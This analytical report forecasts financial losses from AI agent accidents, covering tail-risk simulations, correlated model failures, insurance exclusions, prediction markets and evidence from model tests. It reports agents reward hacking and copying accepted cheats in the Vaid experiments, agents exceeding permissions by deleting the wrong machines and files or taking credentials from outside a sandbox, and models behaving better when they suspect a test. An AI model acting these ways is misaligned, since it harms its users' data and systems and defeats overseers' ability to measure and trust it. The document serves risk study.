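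To apply this method to agents, a computer draws the number of incidents in an imaginary year, for example from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20. If it draws 17, it then draws 17 losses from the severity distribution and adds them up. Repeating this 100,000 times produces 100,000 possible yearly totals. Under Basel II, banks looked for the total that only one year in 1,000 would exceed.

For 20 incidents a year above $1 million, the results would be roughly as follows.

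| Yearly total | Tail index of 1 | Tail index of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | $95 million | $270 million |
| Exceeded in one year in 100 | $2.1 billion | $50 billion |
| Exceeded in one year in 1,000 | $20 billion | $1.4 trillion |

In the worst years, nearly all of the total comes from a single loss. A figure of $1.4 trillion is not credible for an agent accident, so the Pareto rule needs an upper limit. The method lets forecasters supplement scarce data with expert judgment, so they can set that limit by asking how an accident of a given size could happen.

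### What makes a loss large

The size of a loss depends on what the agent can access, how fast it acts, how long the mistake goes unnoticed, how much of the damage is reversible and how many people or companies depend on the system. These factors roughly multiply. Suppose an agent sends 100 mistaken $50 refunds an hour for 10 hours before anyone notices. The company pays out $50,000 and recovers half, so it loses $25,000. If the same agent makes the same mistake for 40 retailers, the total loss is $1 million. Tripling each of the refund size, the speed, the detection time and the number of retailers would raise it to $81 million.

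This multiplication helps explain the heavy tail, because several moderately bad conditions at once can produce a very large loss. Fast software and slow detection are an especially expensive combination. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which can approve an entire defective run before anyone notices, turning one faulty product into thousands of identical insurance claims. If the software is fast enough, even quick detection may not prevent a large loss, as at Knight Capital.

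Companies can cap some of these losses. A limit of $100,000 on an agent's total payments per day caps that day's loss, whereas a limit of $5,000 per payment still allows a loss of $5 million if the agent can make 1,000 payments. Backups that the agent cannot delete limit data loss to whatever changed since the last copy, but they don't cap the cost of an outage if recovery is slow.

Capping the loss from each accident reduces the number of very large losses much more than the total number of incidents. In the example with an index of 0.7, suppose half of the companies limit the loss from any agent accident to $10 million. The expected number of incidents above $100 million falls from 0.8 to 0.4 a year, but the number above $1 million stays at 20. The benefit would be smaller if the companies with the most to lose were the slowest to adopt limits.

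### Many agents on one model

The simulation above treats incidents as independent, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with agents answering forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents on one model was about 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. The number of independent agents that n correlated agents are worth is

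n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

Ten agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.5. These agents answered the same questions, so the correlation should be lower among agents doing different work at different companies.

Using models from several providers only partly solves the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) studied 12 models on 224 programming problems, which are closer to agents' work. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote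 among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity.

The common safeguard of having one agent check another is weaker when both have the same blind spots. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 1,000 and an independent reviewer misses 10% of such mistakes, a mistake gets through in one task out of 10,000. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and misses half, the rate rises to one in 2,000.

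A common-cause failure can also create a very large loss out of many modest ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a faulty model update leads agents at 5,000 companies to corrupt records, at a cost of $200,000 per company. The combined loss is $1 billion, although no company loses $1 million. This adds 0.02 events a year of at least $1 billion, as many as the Pareto rule gives with an index of 1. A severity distribution fitted to individual companies' losses would not include this combined loss, so the forecaster has to add it separately. CrowdStrike's faulty update similarly caused losses at many companies at once.

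Companies give their agents different instructions and permissions, so a flaw in a model will not harm every company that uses it. An outage at the model's provider is more likely to affect them all at once. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL and the consulting firm S-RM include such an outage among four AI loss scenarios.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

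Agents can also fail together because they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report that the task was impossible.

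Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

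Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39% compared with 32%).

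Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One agent in each network had orders to cheat. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

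Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The choice of model matters a lot, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

None of these tasks could cause a financial loss, so the percentages are not incident rates. The closest equivalent in real operations is an agent that gets around a broken approval step and leaves a log showing that the system accepted the change. Other agents that read the log might do the same. If 16 independent agents each had a 7% chance of doing this, about one would do it on average. If the rest saw it succeed and 94% copied it, about 14 more would follow. The experiments are therefore better evidence that failures can cluster within a team than that costly failures are common. A company that runs hundreds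 of agents with a shared record can't treat them as independent trials.

### How insurers treat agent losses

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate these losses, but they have little data. For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI, which Lyons calls "silent AI". Some insurers now exclude the risk, while others clarify their existing cover or sell separate policies.

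The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026. Its *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, which would include most current agents. The broadest of the three forms also excludes advertising injury, such as defamation, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

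Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force by July 31, 2026. These are regulatory filings, so they do not show how many customers have the exclusion. For example, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the insurer AIG obtained the option to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one of the writers of the exclusion forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them, and a lawyer said no leading court case had yet tested such exclusions.

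Cyber insurance matters more for a deleted database or an outage. Most cyber policies are written for losses that start with a security event, such as an intruder gaining access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it, so there may be no security event. Insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, but some were discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure harms many organizations at once. A policy may also have a lower limit for AI losses than for other losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $500,000 limit for AI losses in a policy with $5 million of total cover.

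Dedicated insurance for agents exists. Fortune (2025) describes a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, that audits agents against its own standard and bases the price of cover on the results. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. It also cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for itself. OpenAI's standard terms generally limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so customers can recover little from the company.

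No published claims data yet gives a rate or an average cost for agent accidents. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no such data. For downtime caused by an AI malfunction, more than a third of the underwriters who responded expected a loss of around 15% of a typical policy limit, and a quarter thought it could reach the full limit. No scenario in the survey received more than 19 responses.

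Later figures are not much more specific. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI. CSIS lists AI losses and claims from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion, but the smallest involved a chatbot's false statement and the largest was a copyright settlement, so neither helps to estimate how severe an agent's operational mistakes can be.

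When insurers do publish claims, policy limits will hide the full size of the largest losses, as they did in Verizon's data. Under the Pareto rule, 4% of incidents above $1 million would exceed a policy limit of $25 million if the index is 1, and 10% would if it is 0.7.

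## Forecasting the next year

Several groups have published probabilities for large AI accidents. These forecasts are a useful check on rates drawn from past incidents, though few of the questions are about accidents caused by software agents. The answers also depend on how each question defines AI's role. The dispute over a US missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 shows how much that wording can matter.

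### Published forecasts

In October 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a related Metaculus question that had already resolved, was about a disaster attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Its 84 forecasters gave that a 1% chance, and it did not happen. One correct forecast that an event was unlikely is little evidence of their accuracy.

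Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In its market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, the damage must come from a single event, and each death counts as $10 million. Two smaller Manifold markets, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* and *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, are closer to the subject of agent accidents.

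*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers the largest expert panel that was asked a comparable question. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

| Source and date | Forecasters | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Probably 141 | AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | 80% |
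| Metaculus, October 2025 | Probably 41 | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 | 40% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 71 | AI causes a single event with $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths | 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 |
| Manifold, April 2026 | 7 | Agent does more than $1 billion of damage to a company worth over $10 billion in 2026 | 21% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | 26 | AI loss of control causes more than $100 million in damage in 2026 | 25% |
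| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |

Unlike most of the company surveys described earlier, none of these forecasts comes from a business that sells controls for agents.

The two Manifold questions about 2026 are hard to reconcile. A 25% chance of a loss above $100 million implies a rate of 0.29 such losses a year. Under the Pareto rule, the chance of a loss above $1 billion should then be about 3–6%, yet traders put it at 21% for large companies alone. Part of the gap may arise because the second question also counts a bankruptcy or a 50% fall in the company's market value. With only seven traders, one person's bet can also move the price a lot.

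The expert panel was much less worried about the next few years than the Metaculus forecasters were. Its members gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. The panel's threshold for damage is 100 times as high as the one in the Metaculus question, but its threshold for deaths is lower. If the Metaculus forecasters mainly expected deaths, the panel's figure should have been at least as high as theirs. Either the Metaculus forecasters mostly expected losses between $1 billion and $100 billion, or the two groups disagree about how dangerous AI is.

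*New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the true chance should be lower. Intangible impacts have no clear test, and the survey is little help in estimating dollar losses.

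Forecasters who know one another's work can disagree widely. In 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated how likely AI was to kill more than a million people in a single year of the following decade. Their answers ranged from 1% to 40%.

### From 80% by 2032 to a chance for one year

The Metaculus forecast covers about 6.2 years, from October 2025 to the end of 2031. If the rate is constant, it is

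−ln(1 − 0.80) / 6.2 ≈ 0.26 events a year,

and the chance of at least one event in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.26), or about 23%.

The rate probably won't stay constant, because the use of AI is growing quickly. If the rate rises by 50% each year and the total chance over 2026–2031 is still 80%, the chance is 11% in 2027 and 44% in 2031. If companies instead learn to control AI systems before 2031, more of the risk falls in the early years. The 80% figure is compatible with both patterns.

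In July 2025, Manifold's prices implied a 34% chance of a qualifying event by the end of 2026 and a 45% chance by the end of 2027. The chance of an event in 2027, if none had happened before, was therefore (45 − 34) / (100 − 34), or 17%. In October 2025, the figure for the end of 2027 was still 45%, but the figure for the end of 2026 was down to 25%, which raised the estimate for 2027 to (45 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 27%. The number of traders rose only from 70 to 71 between the two dates, so the estimate for 2027 went up by more than half because a few people changed their minds about 2026.

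### How wording decides the answer

People have disagreed about what counts as an AI accident since the Metaculus question was a draft. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a discussion of that draft, one commenter brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight control software blamed for more than 100 deaths. The commenter didn't consider MCAS AI, but wanted the question to distinguish AI that fails from AI that works reasonably well and is used badly.

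The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, is a difficult case of this kind. A UN mission reported that two US cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform.

The error began long before the war. American analysts had identified the site as a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven later recommended the site as a target for the first day.

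The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that some staff at US Central Command had expected Palantir's Maven software to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff trusted the software's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision.

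Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame the people who gathered intelligence and built the target list over many years. This is compatible with much of Bloomberg's account, because people could have entered the wrong label in the database by mistake and Maven could have passed it on. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

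The number of deaths is high enough for both the Metaculus question and the larger Manifold one, so the answer depends on AI's role.

| Wording | Does Minab count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI malfunction | Probably not | Former officials say the software largely worked as programmed |
| Manifold: AI causes $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths | Unclear | The strike must be one that would not have happened without AI |
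| Manifold: loss of control | Probably not | The terms exclude a system that operates as designed |
| Manifold: agent damages a major company | No | The victim must be a company, and the agent must act directly |
| Agent incident, as defined at the start | No, on current evidence | Maven recommended the target, but people apparently approved the strike |

The test in the larger Manifold question is hard to apply. The school might have been hit without AI, because the military's records listed it as a target. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Someone might have had time to check the listing in a slower campaign.

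The two questions also treat human negligence differently. The Metaculus terms exclude disasters caused by negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. The Manifold question's creator said an accident would clearly count if people had failed to make the checks that a contract required. This difference matters for ordinary agent accidents too, since many involve overly broad permissions or backups that did not work.

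Incident databases have not established what role AI played in the deadly attack on an Iranian school. An automatic classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* (2026) lists AI as the main cause. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) describes a fatal AI error in its summary but labels the event a hazard rather than an incident. A second OECD entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), treats the same strike as harm involving Claude, which Maven reportedly used. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive did not know in June what role Claude had played.

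Neither the Metaculus question nor the larger Manifold one appears to have a public ruling on Minab. A Manifold (2026) question about the strike was about whether an Iranian missile had caused it, and its terms do not mention AI. The expert panel made its forecasts about three months after the strike, which had killed well over 50 people. Any expert who considered the strike an "AI-driven event" should have put the probability at 100%, so the median of 62% suggests that most of them did not.

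A dispute over whether an incident counts can change a forecast as much as new evidence about AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Manifold's question creator will count Minab, and an independent 20% chance of another qualifying event by the deadline. The probability of a "yes" is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, although the risk of a new accident is only 20%.

Other rules can have an even larger effect. One Manifold question about whether AI will be blamed for 1,000 deaths by 2035 counts the total deaths from self-driving cars over many years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The question about damage to a major company excludes faulty code that an agent wrote and a person approved, so even an outage as costly as CrowdStrike's would not count if such code caused it.

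### An illustrative forecast for 2027

This forecast covers accidents worldwide in 2027 in which an agent's action helped cause a loss above $1 million, $100 million or $1 billion and no attacker was involved. It includes accidents that never become public. A fault that affects many companies counts as one accident, with their losses combined.

Three routes lead to an estimate, and each needs several guesses. The table gives a low, middle and high value for every input.

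| Route | Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented incidents | Documented accidents above $1 million a year at 2026 levels of use | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Documented incidents | Use in 2027 as a multiple of use in 2026 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Documented incidents | Change in costly accidents per unit of use | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Documented incidents | Actual accidents for each documented one | 1.6 | 4 | 10 |
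| Older technologies | Companies whose agents can change critical systems | 3,300 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Older technologies | Yearly chance per company of a faulty change costing over $1 million | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Older technologies | Share of changes that agents make without approval | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Older technologies | Agents' failure rate per change relative to people's | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 |
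| Older technologies | Shared failures above $1 billion a year caused by agents | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Published forecasts | AI events above $1 billion a year | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Published forecasts | Share of those that are agent accidents | 7% | 20% | 60% |
| Published forecasts | Agent accidents above $100 million a year | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| All three | Tail index | 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

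**Documented incidents.** No agent accident has a documented cost above $1 million. A common statistical method starts the count at half an event, so one year with no events gives a rate of 0.5 a year. The high value of 2 is below the upper limit of 3 given by the rule of three. Use of the main coding agents more than tripled within 2026, but their access to critical systems probably grows more slowly than the number of users. The last input assumes that a quarter of accidents above $1 million become public with a stated cost.

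The middle estimate is 0.5 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 6 accidents that cost more than $1 million. Using the low value for every input gives 0.2, and using the high value for every input gives 180, but the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range is about 0.9 to 38. Under the Pareto rule with an index of 0.85, 2% of these accidents would cost more than $100 million and 0.3% more than $1 billion.

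The records for two older technologies, trading systems and cloud computing, give similar rates. US broker-dealers had about one accident above $10 million per 1,600 company-years, which implies, under the Pareto rule, a 0.44% yearly chance per company of one above $1 million. About 0.9% of data center operators have an outage above $1 million each year. If 40–70% of those outages follow a change, an operator's yearly chance of a change-related outage that large is 0.4–0.6%.

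The estimate covers only 10,000 companies with comparable systems, because few ordinary businesses have as much at risk as these firms. The middle values give 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 × 1 = 5 accidents costing more than $1 million. Failures like CrowdStrike's need a separate term. If one happens every ten years and agents cause a tenth of them, this term adds 0.01 accidents a year.

**Published forecasts.** The Metaculus rate of 0.26 a year covers all kinds of AI and counts deaths as well as financial losses. Only some of the qualifying events would be agent accidents, since the expert panel most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If 20% are agent accidents, the rate of those costing more than $1 billion is 0.05 a year. For losses above $100 million, the 25% probability on Manifold's loss-of-control question gives a rate of 0.29 a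 year. The Pareto rule then implies about 14 accidents a year above $1 million.

The combined figure below is the geometric mean of the three routes' estimates (the cube root of their product), which keeps one high estimate from dominating. The last column converts this rate to a probability using P = 1 − e^(−rate). The ranges come from combining the low results and the high results in the same way.

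| Loss above | Documented incidents | Older technologies | Published forecasts | Combined | Chance of at least one in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6 (0.9–38) | 5 (0.8–31) | 14 (4–53) | 7.6 (1.4–40) | Over 99% (76% to nearly 100%) |
| $100 million | 0.12 (0.02–0.9) | 0.11 (0.02–0.8) | 0.29 (0.1–0.9) | 0.16 (0.03–0.8) | 14% (3–56%) |
| $1 billion | 0.017 (0.002–0.14) | 0.024 (0.004–0.17) | 0.05 (0.014–0.19) | 0.028 (0.005–0.16) | 3% (0.5–15%) |

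The first two routes agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because both use the same tail index and because the guesses for the number of companies and for agents' share of changes could easily have been three times higher or lower.

A forecaster who needs a single probability should average over the range of possible rates instead of using the middle one. The rate could be several times higher than the middle, and such high rates raise the average more than low rates lower it. If the ranges cover 90% of the possibilities and the uncertainty is lognormal, the average chance is about 20% for a loss above $100 million and 5% for one above $1 billion.

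A loss above $1 million is nearly certain only if we count accidents that companies keep private. For accidents that become public with a stated cost, the first route gives an expected 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5 in 2027, or a 78% chance of at least one, with a range from 26% to almost 100%.

In the first route, the forecast depends most on how many documented accidents already cost more than $1 million. Moving this input from its low to its high value multiplies the forecast by 16. The number of unreported accidents changes the forecast sixfold, and growth in use changes it just over twofold. The tail index has no effect at $1 million, but it changes the forecast fourfold at $100 million and eightfold at $1 billion. Better records of what current accidents cost would therefore improve the forecast much more than better figures on growth.

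### Whether the older rates are too high or too low

The middle values are based on the assumption that an agent's change to a live system is as likely to cause an expensive failure as a person's. There are good reasons to expect a lower rate. The models that agents run on keep improving, and breakdowns per turn declined in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Most of the agents' work is also easy to undo. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions to be irreversible, whereas a completed trade usually can't be reversed. Companies may also learn from their first accidents, as securities firms seem to have done after Knight Capital's failure.

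People may respond to better models by giving them more access and checking them less. Experienced Claude Code users let it act without manual approval about twice as often as new users did. Most companies also lack the automatic limits that regulators require of broker-dealers. When companies share a model, it could make the same mistake at many of them on the same day. Older records mostly don't reflect this risk, because engineers at separate companies rarely make the same mistake at once.

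The total number of costly accidents is unlikely to fall next year because use of agents is growing. If use triples, accidents per unit of use must fall by two-thirds to keep the total constant. The rate of large trading accidents fell by slightly more than that, from 0.67 to 0.18 a year, but between two periods of about a decade each. Agents' safety could improve faster because a provider can update a model for all of its customers at once, but each company has to fix its own permissions and backups.

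For losses above $1 million, older rates are more likely to underestimate the total than overestimate it, unless forecasters adjust them for growth. The direction of the error is less clear for losses above $1 billion. Few agents can yet cause a loss that large on their own, but a fault in a widely used model could do so through thousands of smaller losses.

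## Which observations should change the forecast

The forecast for 2027 put the average chance of an agent accident costing more than $100 million at about 20%. New evidence will arrive all year, including test results for new models, reports of deleted files and incident reports that companies must file by law. Most of it should change the forecast only slightly.

### How much one observation is worth

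An observation is informative if it is more likely when costly incidents are about to become common than when they are not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. Suppose a provider reports that its newest model takes far more destructive actions than the previous one. If such a report appears in 60% of years with an accident above $100 million and 20% of years without one, its likelihood ratio is 3.

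To update a forecast, we convert the probability into odds, multiply by the ratio and convert back. A 20% chance is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, so the new odds are

0.25 × 3 = 0.75,

which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%.

If no such report appears, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 and the forecast falls to 11%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after such a report therefore has to lower it if none appears.

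A news story about a deleted database should barely change the forecast, because such stories now appear often in both bad and ordinary years. If at least one appears in 99% of bad years and 95% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, and seeing one raises the probability of a bad year from 20% to 21%.

Ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent. Two independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the forecast to 69%. Two articles about the same test should count as one report, which would raise it only to 43%.

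### The system card and the GPT-5.6 deletions

In the summer of 2026, the system card for a new OpenAI model described destructive behavior in pre-release tests shortly before users reported deletions.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, when only a small group of partners had access to the models. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9 and includes two tests relevant to deletions by the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests give different impressions.

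One test measured whether Sol could finish a task without overwriting a user's changes in the same workspace. Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites, and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi considered the result appreciably worse.

The other test simulated how OpenAI's staff use Sol. The company took past coding sessions, had Sol redo the last turn and used an AI monitor to grade what it did. Sol more often took actions of severity 3, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase in its staff's real use of the model. In one case, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

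OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. The highest rate in its chart is 0.00251, or about one in 400 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This rate appears to be for circumventing restrictions, so the rate of destructive actions was probably lower. But at one in 400, a developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see such an action about once a month.

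The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of startup founder Matt Shumer's files to July 10, one day after the full card and two weeks after the preview. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Shumer had let the agent run directly on his computer with full access. In the other case, according to the agent's output, it had mistakenly run destructive tests that cleared the database tables.

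OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said the company had investigated "a handful" of reports. Most often, the model had full access and was running without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach). It tried to point $HOME, the setting that gives the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. OpenAI had patched the fault by August 20, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

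### What one sequence can show

The timing fits the idea that the test predicted the deletions, but the behavior it measured was involved in only some of them. OpenAI's monitor checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it was exceeding its instructions. The model did this in the virtual machine case, but OpenAI called the deletion of the personal folders an honest mistake, and a model can become more careless without becoming more willing to exceed its instructions.

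Similar deletions had happened before. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac by including the home directory in a cleanup command. A user's post, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), describes files disappearing in March while an agent was running on GPT-5.4. With millions of people using coding agents, a few deletions are likely after almost any major release, whatever its system card says. The card may also have made users and journalists quicker to connect a deletion with the model.

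One correct warning is very little data. If every success rate for such warnings was equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval for that rate after one correct warning runs from 16% to 99%. A proper test would compare deletions per unit of use across many releases, including those with reassuring results.

OpenAI has tried something similar for chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations with a new model to predict its behavior, then compared the predictions with its behavior after release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a behavior changed by at least half. The company's older test, which used deliberately difficult prompts, was correct in 7.

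If each test is equally accurate for increases and decreases, the simulation's 12 correct predictions and one wrong one give a rough likelihood ratio of 12, compared with 7/6, or about 1.2, for the older test. Allowing for sampling error alone, the simulation's true ratio could be as low as 1.8.

The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming nothing would change, and its largest error was 21-fold. The main study excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Mistakes that cost $100 million are probably much rarer than that.

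Even an accurate test of small failures is weak evidence about very large losses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model will raise the rate of destructive actions. Suppose also that the chance of an accident above $100 million is 24% if the rate rises and 16% if it doesn't. A test result that is 12 times as likely if the rate will rise than if it won't makes the rise 92% likely. But the chance of the accident only increases from 20% to 23%, because it depends mostly on permissions and backups rather than on the model. The GPT-5.6 results justify an adjustment of at most about three percentage points.

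### Tests that models recognize

Another pre-release result, by contrast, suggests fewer incidents. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the same improvement, but both articles rely on Anthropic's tests, so they count as one observation.

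In OpenAI's internal traffic, Sol once searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine to restart a failed job. An agent that does this can cause accidents in systems its user never meant it to use, so a 13-fold reduction in this behavior would be valuable if it is real.

But Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate its failures in ordinary use. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, in which awareness of being tested reduced covert behavior.

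In an extreme case, Mythos 5.2 might have recognized 90% of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. All the violations would then come from the other 10%, at a rate of 31%, not far below Mythos 5's rate. Nothing published shows that this happened, but the headline figure alone doesn't rule it out.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested also doesn't establish how often it recognizes tests. Transformer reports that Apollo found fewer such comments from Sol than from GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without saying so.

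Models are less likely to recognize a test when it replays real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional test sets. A fall in violations that also appears in replayed or live traffic should therefore change the forecast more than one found only in a constructed sandbox.

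If Mythos's suspicion that it was being tested cuts the likelihood ratio of its result from 12 to 3, running the previous calculation in reverse lowers the forecast from 20% to 18%. The Sol and Mythos results then roughly cancel out. How much each result matters also depends on how many agents run on that model, because a safer model used by only a few companies barely reduces the number of incidents worldwide.

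### When near misses predict losses

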